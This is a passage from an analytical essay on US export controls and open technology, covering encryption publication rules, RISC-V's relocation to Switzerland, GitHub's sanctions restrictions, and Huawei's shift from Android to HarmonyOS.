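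The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test. It sent the case back so the district court could consider the amended rules. No appeals court issued a lasting decision that the government must let people publish encryption code. People are free to publish it under Commerce Department regulations, which the department could change.

### How the Commerce Department freed public code

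In January 2000, while both cases were pending, Commerce made the first large change by creating an exception for unrestricted encryption source code. It did so partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development, as it explained in the Federal Register (2000). A developer could publish such code without a licence after sending the government a copy or its internet address. In October, Commerce extended the exception to free-of-charge object code compiled from that source (Federal Register (2000)).

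These exceptions left the underlying control in place. In 2016 Commerce removed public encryption source code from the regulations entirely, provided the developer had sent notice, according to GW Thompson Law. Since 29 March 2021, most developers have not had to send notice (Goodwin, *Spring Cleaning*, 2021).

The published exclusion is simpler for other kinds of software. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software is "published" when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. It can be posted on an open website, put in a public library or presented at a conference open to the interested public. The export regulations then do not apply, so nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere, including to an organisation on the Entity List.

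The exemption for published software has extra conditions for encryption code, and it still treats printed and electronic copies differently. A printed book of encryption code is automatically outside the regulations, while an electronic copy has to qualify.

### A public repository and a private one

Suppose a programmer in Boston writes a program that locks files with AES, a cipher the US government adopted as a standard. The regulations classify strong encryption software like this as 5D002. She can store the code in an online folder, called a repository, that is either public, so anyone can read and copy it, or private and shared with five colleagues, one of them in Shanghai.

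She first has to ask whether the code is publicly available. The code in the public repository is, as long as she lets readers pass it on. She may still charge a royalty to companies that sell products based on it. The private repository fails this test because only five people can see it. A site that admitted anyone who promised to keep the code secret would also fail, however many people joined.

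Next she checks whether the cryptography is standard. AES is, so she has nothing to report. If she had used a secret cipher of her own, she would have to email the code's address to BIS and a second government office. She would have to email them again if she moved the code, but not if she edited it at the same address. Cryptography is "non-standard", roughly, if no recognised standards body has approved the method and nobody has published it, according to both *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* and the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*.

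The public code passes both parts of the test, so the export regulations don't cover it. They don't cover the compiled program that users run either, because its source code qualifies. A Chinese military laboratory can download either one without the developer needing a licence.

The private code is still subject to the regulations, and she exports it if she gives a copy to the colleague in Shanghai. By default, 5D002 software needs a licence for every country except Canada. But a broad exception, known as ENC, covers most encryption products, so she may well be able to share the code lawfully if she meets the exception's conditions, which she has to check. If the colleague works for a firm on the Entity List, she also has to check that firm's entry.

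The two folders may contain exactly the same characters, yet the law treats the more widely shared copy more leniently. Officials cannot control who receives a public file, and licensing publication would burden scientists and teachers. These reasons explain the leniency better than the aim of keeping a capability from a rival, which would seem to require the opposite rule.

### What publication does not free

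The exclusion covers only information and software, so a device built from a published design can still need a licence. It also does not automatically cover products that contain public code. If a company builds the Boston program into a closed commercial product, that product is a new item and the company must assess all of it, according to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*.

The exemption also does not cover unpublished know-how shared through private technical help. If an engineer explains controlled know-how of this kind to a foreign colleague, the conversation can count as an export even when both are in Boston. Repeating what is already in public documents does not count. The regulations also restrict some services by Americans anywhere in the world, including certain support for missile programmes and foreign military intelligence, whether or not the software involved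 is public.

Sanctions still apply after software is published. An American who sold technical support for the Boston program to a bank on the SDN List could break the law, even though the bank may download the program freely. Sanctions later led Linux developers to remove Russian maintainers.

Commerce can also withdraw the exclusion from particular kinds of file. Since 2020 it has kept controls on files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. It is unsettled whether AI model weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

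### The security objection

The security agencies argued against publication because it would leave them unable to read some information. A senior State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to national security, and gave the examples of military communications, terrorists and drug smugglers. The National Security Agency wanted controls based on what the software does, regardless of the ideas its author meant to convey. Prosecutors made a similar argument about criminals and terrorists in the PGP investigation, according to eWeek's *A New Era for PGP*.

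One reply was that everyone else needed protection too. The Ninth Circuit majority pointed out that email was easy to intercept and that people put themselves at risk by sending a credit card number. Users told Zimmermann that PGP had saved lives under oppressive governments. He has since used the security argument in favor of encryption, saying that Europe needs end-to-end encryption to protect itself from Chinese interception through Huawei's 5G equipment. Wouters (2021), in *PGP turns 30*, agreed about the need but thought Europe had more to fear from American interception.

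The other reply was that the controls withheld little from other countries. The Independent reported in 1996 that foreign companies were already selling encryption packages and that American firms wanted permission to compete with them. PGP used algorithms from the open academic literature, including a cipher designed in Switzerland.

Neither reply disproves the agencies' claim that they would lose intelligence, and outsiders cannot measure how much they lost. The second reply is strongest for a large state, which could employ its own cryptographers, and weaker for a small criminal group, which gained a good deal from a free, ready-made tool. The controls therefore probably restrained great-power rivals less than the word "munition" suggests.

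### Who gained, and who depended on whom

Foreign rivals gained capability from published encryption, or at least got it sooner and more cheaply, but this did not make American messages less secure. If Russia encrypts its diplomatic cables well, Washington can read fewer of them, but American cables are as safe as before. The United States therefore lost part of its intelligence advantage, but publication also gave its banks, shops and private citizens better protection, which the economy came to rely on.

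Foreign users depended little on the United States. With the source code, they could inspect, compile and repair encryption software without American help, and foreign volunteers were soon improving PGP for everyone, including Americans. Export controls also gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere, which may have further reduced dependence on American suppliers.

The controls also made developers duplicate work. Printing thousands of lines of code in the United States and scanning them in Europe added nothing to the program. The 2000 rules let developers on both sides of the Atlantic work from the same files.

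The case offers the least evidence on political tension. Zimmermann wrote that PGP upset several foreign governments as well as parts of his own, but the main fight was between the US government and American programmers, professors and companies. The case therefore cannot show whether sharing technology makes rival states less hostile to each other, and the argument that open development dampens races depends on that effect.

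### Why encryption is an imperfect guide

Snuffle's source code fills fewer than four printed pages, while PGP's took a large book. Both programs ran on computers that their users already owned, so once the code was public, the government had almost nothing left to withhold.

When a technology needs scarce hardware, as leading AI models do, a government can still restrict the hardware after the software is published. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore weak evidence that chip controls will fail. Scarce hardware also changes who benefits from publication. Anyone with a home computer could use PGP, but the largest open-weight models are most useful to companies and governments with data centres, which are also the most likely to race.

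Encryption is also mainly defensive, whereas an AI model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. A rival's copy can therefore threaten the country that published the model. Supporters of open AI can cite the 1990s as good evidence that governments struggle to recall published code, but they need separate evidence that the benefits to defenders will again outweigh what rivals gain.

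## RISC-V moves its legal home to Switzerland

Publishing a chip standard such as RISC-V gives foreign users much less than publishing PGP did, because PGP was a working program and a chip standard leaves nearly all the engineering to be done. American and Chinese companies, including some on the Entity List, develop RISC-V together, and the body that publishes it has been a Swiss association since 2020.

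### What an instruction set fixes

An instruction set architecture specifies the exact pattern of ones and zeros for each command a processor accepts. In RISC-V, the pattern 00000000011000101000001110110011 makes the processor add the numbers held in slots 5 and 6 and put the result in slot 7. On an Intel or Arm processor, the same pattern would trigger some other command, or none. Programmers rarely write these patterns themselves. They use a program called a compiler, which has to produce different patterns for each architecture. This makes it hard to leave an architecture that has a lot of software, or to launch a new one.

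Two processor architectures dominate the market. x86, from the American firms Intel and AMD, runs most laptops and desktops, and Arm's runs almost all phones, according to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Both architectures are proprietary, and even large companies pay to use them. Apple licenses its architecture from Arm, and AMD licenses from Intel, CSET notes. The owner can refuse a licence or charge more for the next one, and the owner's government can forbid the owner from granting one.

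RISC-V has no owner in that sense. Krste Asanović and his graduate students Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman started it at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2010. RISC-V International, the standards body, says that the underlying ideas are at least 40 years old and that the Berkeley projects filed no patents on the technology. It attributes the worldwide interest in RISC-V to its being a common standard to which people can port software. The standard has a small core of basic instructions, and designers can add optional groups of instructions, called extensions, for particular jobs. They can also add private instructions without asking permission.

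### From specification to finished chip

People who argue about "access to RISC-V" often mean different things, because a finished chip needs at least four things and the standard supplies only one.

| What a chip company needs | What it consists of | Does the standard supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The instructions and their exact patterns | Yes, free of charge |
| Core design | Circuits that carry out the instructions | No. A company designs its own, buys one or adapts an open one |
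| Chip-design software | Programs for laying out and checking the circuits | No |
| Fabrication | A factory, with its equipment and materials | No |

American start-ups such as SiFive and Tenstorrent sell core designs that follow the RISC-V standard, and scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have released one called XiangShan. The American chip controls of October 2022 did not restrict architectures except in narrow circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists design software, manufacturing equipment and fabrication processes as separate specialised inputs to an advanced chip. A Chinese company that switches from Arm to RISC-V therefore still needs the same design software and factory, though it no longer needs Arm's licence.

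### The move

Companies set up the RISC-V Foundation, a Delaware non-profit, in 2015. In 2018 and 2019, its members told the foundation that they wanted to be sure they would keep access to the standard before they invested heavily in it. At a summit in December 2018, the foundation first mentioned its plan to move.

Calista Redmond, then the foundation's chief executive, explained the decision to Reuters the following November, in an interview published in Prothom Alo's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Members from around the world had told her they "would be a lot more comfortable" if the foundation were not incorporated in the United States. She would not name the members who had prompted the move. The foundation had more than 325 members, including the American chip company Qualcomm and China's Alibaba and Huawei. Its seven directors, all of whom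 worked in North America, voted unanimously for the move. Redmond saw no "credible threat" to the collaboration yet, and called the move an insurance policy.

The new association was formed in Switzerland in March 2020. RISC-V International says "There have not been any export restrictions on RISC-V in the US" and denies that it moved because of any one country, company or event. CSIS, however, writes that the organisation left to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. The dates partly support RISC-V International's denial. The foundation announced its intention to move months before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so the listing cannot have started the plan, though it very likely made the foundation more committed to it.

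Other standards groups had the same worry. In June 2019 more than two dozen of them, including those behind Ethernet and SD memory cards, asked the Commerce Department whether they could still work with Huawei. They feared that officials might treat a closed technical discussion as a transfer of sensitive technology. The department published an opinion in August, but lawyers for the groups still found the rules confusing. William Reinsch, who ran export controls under President Clinton, concluded that companies facing tight controls can go overseas.

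Some Republicans were angry. Senator Tom Cotton called the move "short-sighted at best", and outrageous if public money had paid for the technology. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did not fund the original definition of RISC-V, but it funded later research that used it. A DARPA spokesman told Reuters that the agency had intended the RISC-V work it funded to be public.

### What changed in law

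The specification was already outside the export regulations before the move, because they exclude published information. The move changed the nationality of the body that admits members, runs the meetings and issues new versions. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote CSET's analysis, concludes that BIS can no longer restrict the publication of RISC-V standards or keep Chinese companies out of the process, so its only clear option is to restrict Americans.

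Suppose an engineer at a Texas chip company belongs to a RISC-V working group with an engineer from Huawei. Huawei can download the finished specification without a licence, as it could in 2019. The Swiss association can give Huawei a seat on its board without any American body's approval. But if the Texas engineer privately sends the Huawei engineer controlled, unpublished know-how about her company's own processor, she may need a licence, just as she would have under the Delaware foundation. BIS's later exemption for standards work reduces her legal risk but doesn't cover everything she might say. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer for standards groups, pointed out in 2019 that American limits on technology transfers to Chinese firms would apply wherever the foundation was based.

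The association still relies on the United States for operational and technical support, which the Linux Foundation, an American organisation, has provided since November 2018. This support may include member management, accounting and legal services. A US government order to the Linux Foundation could therefore disrupt the association's daily work, though it could not stop publication. Switzerland could also impose restrictions, but the members judged that risk to be smaller than the risk of American intervention.

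### Congress asks for licences

In October 2023, several senior members of Congress called for limits on American work with Chinese companies on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance in chip-design patents and know-how, according to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. Lawmakers Want to Block China from 'American' RISC-V*.

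The House Select Committee on China (2023) followed with a formal request in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 November. Eighteen lawmakers, five of them Democrats, backed it, as Firstpost's *US lawmakers press Biden for plans* reported. They wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before engaging with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. They argued that this would show the government who was working with whom and stop companies from passing on expertise without approval.

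Their evidence was mostly about Chinese participation. They cited a report that China accounted for half of the RISC-V chips shipped worldwide in 2022. Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, was reportedly working with RISC-V. A new Chinese working committee on RISC-V included Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, and the National University of Defense Technology, both also on the list. These facts show that restricted organisations wanted RISC-V, but not that American engineers had told them anything beyond the public specification.

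The Commerce Department answered in April 2024 that it was "working to review potential risks and assess whether there are appropriate actions" within its powers, according to Slashdot's *America's Commerce Department is Reviewing China's Use of RISC-V Chips*. It seems never to have published a conclusion. A year later the consultant Baums predicted an "imminent" crackdown on open source, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control Crackdown on Open Source Tech Consultant Says* (2025). He suggested the government might put Chinese contributors to RISC-V on the Entity List, as it had Huawei. In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner was still asking BIS to act.

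By November 2026 Congress had turned to other parts of the chip industry. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and another would require companies to track the chips. American companies were still working openly with Chinese ones on RISC-V that autumn, which suggests that the licence requirement in the 2023 letter had not come into force.

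### Would restriction slow China down?

The lawmakers' best argument is about future controls. Specialised AI chips mostly use their makers' own instruction sets, so RISC-V does little to help China replace the chips that Washington restricts now. But BIS does not intend to loosen its performance limit, and ordinary processors keep getting faster. Feldgoise expects that even the processors in phones and computers will probably exceed the limit one day. China would then want to build restricted processors at home, and a mature free architecture would help it do so.

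Serge Leef of DARPA went further, and thought it "not unlikely" that RISC-V would let Chinese companies "save 20 years of engineering". The specification alone seems unlikely to save that much, since most of the engineering goes into cores and software. His claim is more plausible if he was also counting the open core designs and ported programs built around the standard.

*Understanding “RISC-y Business”* (2023) explains, without endorsing the idea, that a restriction could make sense even if it hurt American companies. Its supporters would accept slower progress for everyone in return for a better relative position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint work lets American chips improve by 10 per cent a year and Chinese chips by 15. If Washington withdraws its engineers and the rates fall to 8 and 9, both countries do worse, but China gains one percentage point a year on the United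 States instead of five. If the American rate falls to 8 but the Chinese rate falls only to 14, China gains six points a year and the policy has backfired.

So the dispute depends largely on whether China or the United States would lose more if they stopped working together on RISC-V. Feldgoise doubts that a split would slow China much, because RISC-V matters so much to its plans for self-reliance that work on the standard would probably continue without Americans. He expects American start-ups to move abroad and larger firms to return to proprietary architectures that suit them less well. CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* adds that Americans would lose their influence over a standard they already use in spacecraft computing and military research. Another critic, in *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, expects Arm to benefit most, since it already has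 a near-monopoly in processors for embedded devices.

CSIS also argues that there is little to leak, because companies compete on their own processors and work on the standard does not require them to share confidential designs. This is persuasive about formal documents, since a company already has reason to guard its designs from competitors, but less conclusive about conversation. Anyone who proposes a new instruction has to justify it to the association's technical committee, and a good justification may reveal something about what a company is building and why. Neither side has documented a case of harm from such talk, which makes a broad licence requirement hard to justify.

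Warner (2025) made a narrower proposal. He accepted that export rules should leave most open-source technology alone, but objected to membership bodies that Chinese firms on the Entity List help govern, naming Huawei and Phytium, a Chinese processor company. He asked BIS to consider applying its "deemed export" power, which covers controlled know-how that Americans share with foreigners, to American companies' contributions to such bodies. But this power does not cover published material either. It could cover private drafts and discussions, so companies might respond by publishing earlier, which would give China the same information sooner.

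Warner also noted the irony that American companies promoted RISC-V to avoid paying licence fees to other American and allied companies, and in doing so created an alternative that Chinese firms could use too. Nvidia began replacing its own small controllers with RISC-V ones in 2015 and by October 2024 expected to ship a billion RISC-V cores. Qualcomm has shipped more than 650 million. A policy meant to deny China the standard would now disrupt these companies as well.

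### Chinese chips and who makes them

The Chinese government supports RISC-V, and CSIS quotes a Chinese article on the motive: "You cannot build a house on someone else's foundation." Companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan have received incentives to use RISC-V, and a Beijing research institute that brings together the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent develops designs for others to build on. In March 2025 news reports described plans for national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips.

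The Chinese market for RISC-V main control chips grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan cited in China Daily's *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, but there is little doubt that the market has grown.

Performance has improved too. Alibaba's XuanTie C950 runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and scores above 70 per core on SPECint2006, a general speed test, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026). Alibaba has also adapted it to run AI models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The test's publisher retired it in 2018, so the score is better evidence of progress among RISC-V designs than of parity with the newest Intel or Arm processors. In 2025 CSIS thought RISC-V was at least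 ten years from competing in mainstream consumer electronics, and noted that the first RISC-V laptops were slower than ordinary ones. One obstacle to using RISC-V in servers has gone. The first full version of a common server specification came out in 2026, giving operating systems and hardware makers a single interface, according to TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*.

快科技 reports the C950's speed but names no factory for it, and the factory matters more to the question of dependence. In January 2025, the Hangzhou company SpacemiT announced a server processor with up to 64 RISC-V cores on a 12-nanometre-class process, several generations behind the most advanced chips of the time. A free instruction set does not help a company get access to a better production line. A Chinese company that uses a foreign factory depends on foreign governments to allow the order, and one that uses a Chinese factory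 depends on equipment that Washington and its allies restrict.

Ni Guangnan, a Chinese academician who has long promoted RISC-V, put its share of the world processor market at 25 per cent in 2026. Many RISC-V processors are small controllers inside other products, such as Nvidia's graphics chips, and one product may contain several. If each controller is counted, RISC-V could make up a quarter of all processors even if nearly every laptop and phone still runs on x86 or Arm.

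Without RISC-V, the Chinese government could have backed LoongArch, an instruction set designed by the Chinese company Loongson. RISC-V's advantage over a purely national architecture is the software that Americans, Europeans and others write for it. RISC-V has therefore added to Chinese capability, but by less than it would have if China had no alternative. Chinese companies have become less dependent on Arm and Intel, especially for simple chips and new designs, and even those that stay with Arm can threaten to leave. They still depend as much as before on design tools and advanced factories.

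### Who still writes the standard

American and Chinese organisations still develop the standard together. In October 2026 the association's public list showed 89 Chinese and 87 American members, together 42 per cent of the total, according to 快科技. Half of the members in the most senior class were Chinese and 38 per cent were American. CSIS found the same shares a year earlier, when 12 of the 24 senior members were Chinese and nine were American, so there is no sign that Americans are leaving the top tier. The chief technology officer of MIPS, an American supplier of processor designs, described working closely with Chinese companies on standardisation.

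Chinese members also influence the standard that American companies use. On 31 August 2026 the association's board approved an extension for protecting areas of a computer's memory, developed under the leadership of a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. American companies can build it into their chips like anyone else. Before the move, the board that made such decisions was based entirely in North America. By 2025 Chinese firms held nearly half the seats, according to Warner. Moving to Switzerland kept the Chinese members in the association, but it also coincided with a loss of American control, as Cotton and his colleagues had feared.

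A shared standard means the two countries don't have to write the same compilers and operating-system code twice. This benefit lasts only while their versions stay compatible, and the freedom to add instructions to RISC-V makes that harder. Xia Xianzhao of CATARC, a Chinese automotive research body, told an industry seminar that standards mean "finding constraints within freedom", according to Gasgoo's *RISC-V, How to Define Standards?* (2026). Gasgoo warned that without limits, different companies' extensions and programming tools will diverge. This can happen within one country for ordinary commercial reasons. An American withdrawal would make it more likely between countries, and companies selling in both markets would then have to support two versions.

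Qi Xiaoning, an Alibaba vice-president, claims that RISC-V also has a political benefit. He told a conference in July 2026 that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe work on it "as one unified ecosystem", and he compared the collaboration to trade, which he said promotes friendship between countries (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). The collaboration may well improve relations among engineers, but their governments show little sign of getting on better. Washington extended its controls on AI chips during the same years, and Beijing backed RISC-V largely to protect itself from such measures. Members of Congress also began complaining about the standard itself, although this has so far led to letters and a review but apparently no restriction.

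## GitHub and Android under US restrictions

A chip designer who has downloaded the RISC-V specification can work for years without contacting its publisher. Programmers who use GitHub usually also need its servers to store unfinished work and discuss changes, and companies that sell Android phones outside China usually need Google to provide the app store their customers expect. In 2019, US restrictions cut some programmers and phone makers off from these services but left them free to download the code. Iranian programmers later regained access to GitHub under a licence. Huawei lost Google's apps and later built an operating system that no longer runs Android programs.

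### GitHub restricts accounts

GitHub relies on Git, a free program that stores a project's files and their change history on each developer's computer. A developer who loses a GitHub account can keep working from those files, but loses anything stored only on GitHub's servers and the easiest way to reach collaborators.

In July 2019, GitHub restricted the account of Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old Russian who had lived in Crimea all his life, because of US sanctions on Crimea. His private repositories stopped working and his personal website, which GitHub hosted, returned an error, although he could still create and delete public repositories, according to DevClass. Kashkin maintained a program called GameHub on GitHub, and he warned that he might not be able to continue. *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (Short, 2019) reported that an appeal could not help him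 because he would have had to prove that he did not live in Crimea.

GitHub imposed similar limits in Iran, Syria, Cuba and North Korea, according to Potoroaca's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea*. Users there lost private repositories and paid services but could still reach public repositories, including other people's open-source projects, only for personal and non-commercial purposes. GitHub used internet addresses and payment records to determine users' locations, and said it did not restrict people based on nationality. IASGE, a team that studies how scholars use such sites, reports in *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* that GitHub still restricted an engineer who said he lived and worked in Finland.

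Many users complained most about the lack of warning. They learned of the restriction only after it had taken effect, when they could not export their private work. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the company's understanding of the law ruled out advance notice. IASGE pointed out that GitLab, a competing host, had given users in the same places time to download their code before it moved to Google's servers. In *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), GitHub acknowledged that sanctions designed for traditional goods and financial products raise new legal questions for digital services. Some of the harm therefore probably came from GitHub's cautious reading of the rules.

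Within days, GitHub let restricted users regain access to a private repository by making it public, but they could not reverse the choice. A student could recover her thesis code only by making it visible to everyone, including her own government. The encryption rules also have the odd effect of favouring the more public copy.

### Iran's licence and the rules now

In January 2021 GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that the US Treasury's OFAC had licensed it to offer developers in Iran all its services, public and private, free and paid. This ended a cut-off of about 17 months. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), losing foreign services affects more than programmers, because Iranians then have to rely largely on domestic services that the state can monitor, which is especially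 dangerous for dissidents.

In 2022 the Treasury expanded a general licence for Iran, a standing permission that companies can use without applying for individual licences. GitHub expected this to help other platforms extend their services to Iranians.

More than four years after the Iranian licence, GitHub said that relaxed US sanctions and export controls would let it restore private and paid features throughout Syria. GitHub's website rules now differ widely by territory.

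| Territory | What developers can use on GitHub's website |
|---|---|
| Iran | All services, free and paid, under the Treasury licence |
| Cuba | Generally all services, free and paid |
| Syria | Private and paid features again, as well as public repositories |
| Crimea, and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk | Free public repositories, for non-commercial use |
| North Korea | Nothing |

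GitHub's restrictions vary by product. Programmers in Iran can store code on the site, but GitHub may not supply Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to Iran or Cuba without authorisation. Syrians can now use Copilot, but GitHub still lists Syria among the countries to which nobody may export Enterprise Server, the version that customers install on their own machines.

Services can also stay closed after the law has changed. When the Treasury eased its Syrian sanctions in 2025, the digital-rights group EFF expected companies to take some time to catch up. A forum post, *Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria*, asked GitLab to lift its restrictions after OFAC had removed the Syrian regulations. Fedora, a free Linux-based operating system, reopened to Syrians only after Congress repealed another sanctions law in December 2025 and after a months-long legal review, according to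 Fedora Magazine's *Mrhbaan Syria! Fedora now available in Syria*. This caution is understandable, because a company earns little from customers in a poor, sanctioned country and risks a penalty if it reopens too early.

The GitHub restrictions probably did not hold back the Iranian state. Its engineers could still read all the public code, and they could use free software to host private code on their own servers. The restrictions mostly hurt students and freelancers.

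### China prepares substitutes

GitHub did not impose these territorial restrictions on mainland China. However, Borak reports in *China pins its hopes on Gitee as an open source alternative* that people there began to worry in 2019 that the United States might cut them off, as it was cutting Huawei off from American technology. In July 2020 China's industry ministry chose Gitee, a site that a Shenzhen company had started in 2013, to build an independent Chinese platform for open-source code, with planned help from ten organisations, including Huawei. The government was responding to the possibility of a cutoff, which Washington had not imposed and might never impose.

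By May 2022 Gitee had 8 million users and more than 20 million projects, while GitHub had more than 83 million users and 200 million projects, according to South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code*. That month Gitee temporarily closed its public repositories so that staff could review each by hand. It said only that it acted "out of necessity", at a time when Beijing was tightening online censorship. Programmers were angry, since a host that publishes code only after review is a poor replacement for one that publishes it immediately.

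American restrictions were only one cause of the Chinese code hosts, since Beijing's own controls also gave programmers a reason to want a domestic host. The Chinese authorities briefly blocked GitHub in 2013, and connections from China are still unreliable. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) leaves China out of its ranking of countries by GitHub activity, notes the access problem, and lists a Chinese version of GitLab and a Tencent service as alternatives alongside Gitee.

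Huawei has since backed a competitor to Gitee called GitCode, which its cloud business launched in 2023 with CSDN, a Chinese developer community. GitCode keeps continually updated copies of more than 2 million GitHub projects, according to its *About Us*. The database project openGauss (2025) told its developers that it was moving from Gitee to GitCode that April. OpenHarmony, the open base of Huawei's operating system, completed the same move in September, according to the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source organisation.

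Code also travels in the other direction. A project within the foundation copies OpenHarmony from GitCode to GitHub once a day because developers outside China suffer slow downloads and dropped connections, according to Eclipse Oniro's *OpenHarmony Mirror*. The copying is one-way, so corrections made on GitHub have to reach GitCode by another route. At least one OpenHarmony repository has failed to copy because it contains files above GitHub's two-gigabyte limit. Keeping two copies takes few resources, but it makes programmers in different countries less likely to see each other's corrections.

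Chinese programmers still use GitHub, and for now Chinese code-hosting sites are mainly a backup in case they lose access to it. China ranks second in the world in open-source contributions, according to Chen and Jiang's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*. They also found that, where contributors' locations were known, people in China made 18.7 per cent of the contributions to prominent open-source projects related to large language models, and Americans made 37.4 per cent.

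### Huawei loses Google's apps

Android had about 73 per cent of the world's mobile market in May 2025, according to *Open code, closed system* (2025) by OSW, a Warsaw think tank. Google publishes Android's base code as the Android Open Source Project, and anyone can build a phone system from it. But the Play app store, Maps and YouTube are closed programs, as is the background software that many apps use for notifications and location. A manufacturer needs Google's agreement to install them.

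After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company could still use and change Android's open-source code, but American companies needed a licence to send it closed software that the controls covered. Google then announced it would suspend some of its business with Huawei (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

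New Huawei models soon went on sale abroad without the Play store. A buyer in Madrid could make calls and browse the web, but had to find apps elsewhere, and some of those apps failed without Google's background software. Buyers in mainland China were affected much less, because Google's services had long been unavailable there and Chinese phone makers ran their own app stores.

Huawei unveiled HarmonyOS in August 2019, first for its smart televisions. In September 2020 it gave the basic code to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source body, for the OpenHarmony project (Ma, 2026, *Huawei honors over 70,000 employees, partners*). Early phone versions of HarmonyOS still used Android's open code (Fortune, 2024) and ran Android apps. In August 2023, before the break with Android, Huawei said HarmonyOS was on more than 700 million devices (Fortune, 2024).

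Huawei broke from Android with HarmonyOS 5 in October 2024. It wrote its own programming language and its own kernel, the central program that shares out a device's processor and memory. It used neither the Linux kernel nor Android's open-source code, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). Android apps do not run on HarmonyOS 5 unless their developers rebuild them.

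### How far HarmonyOS has spread

The new system took ten months to reach 10 million devices and about two more to reach 20 million, according to Li, in *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS 5 Top 20 Million*. In December 2025 it passed 27 million. Gizmochina (2025) reported that Huawei called this its "survival line", the smallest number of devices that would keep developers interested. By 2 December 2026 the total was above 103 million, according to Ma. These are Huawei's own figures, and they include tablets and computers.

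TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world’s third-largest mobile operating system, China’s MIIT says* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry gave HarmonyOS that ranking in August, though it is a distant third. The research firm Counterpoint put its share of China's smartphone market at 19 per cent in November, ahead of Apple's iOS for the fourth quarter in a row. Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) reports a Chinese commentator's much lower figure of about 7.8 per cent, calculated by dividing 100 million devices by an estimated 1.28 billion active mobile users. Counterpoint's figure reflects recent sales, while the lower one compares HarmonyOS devices in use with all mobile users, many of whom keep a phone for years.

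Huawei has barely taken HarmonyOS abroad. Its phones outside China still run EMUI, which is based on Android. In June 2026, HarmonyOS had more than 400,000 apps and services, but people outside China could use only about 17,000 of them (Li, 2026, *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS Exceed 66 Million*).

Huawei says it has spent more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on HarmonyOS. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, said in September 2025 that over 10,000 research and development staff a year had worked on the system for six years, which comes to at least 60,000 staff-years. App makers then had to rewrite their programs, and Huawei spent nearly 10 billion yuan helping them. Most of this effort reproduced what Android phones could already do, so phone users gained much less from it than China, which got a backup that no American company can withdraw.

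Some of the work was new. According to Liu and Zhang, OpenHarmony has attracted more than 14,000 contributors and has over 120 industry-specific versions, including ones for power, water and manufacturing. Anyone, including Americans, may build on that code. Huawei has in effect copied Google's arrangement of a proprietary phone system built on an open base.

### Whether the restriction caused the split

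Many Chinese commentators credit American pressure. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Liu and Zhang that the pressure had "to a certain extent, pushed China to increase investment" in operating systems and chips. OSW says that sanctions directly prompted Huawei to develop HarmonyOS. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenHarmony as a way to rely less on a platform that outsiders govern.

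The dates complicate this account, because Ma reports that Huawei began work on its own kernel in 2016, three years before the United States added it to the Entity List. According to OSW, Chinese leaders have been interested in open source since about 2015 as a way to depend less on the United States. Huawei told its story at an awards ceremony, where it had an incentive to present HarmonyOS as a long-planned success, but it probably did have a kernel under development before the listing.

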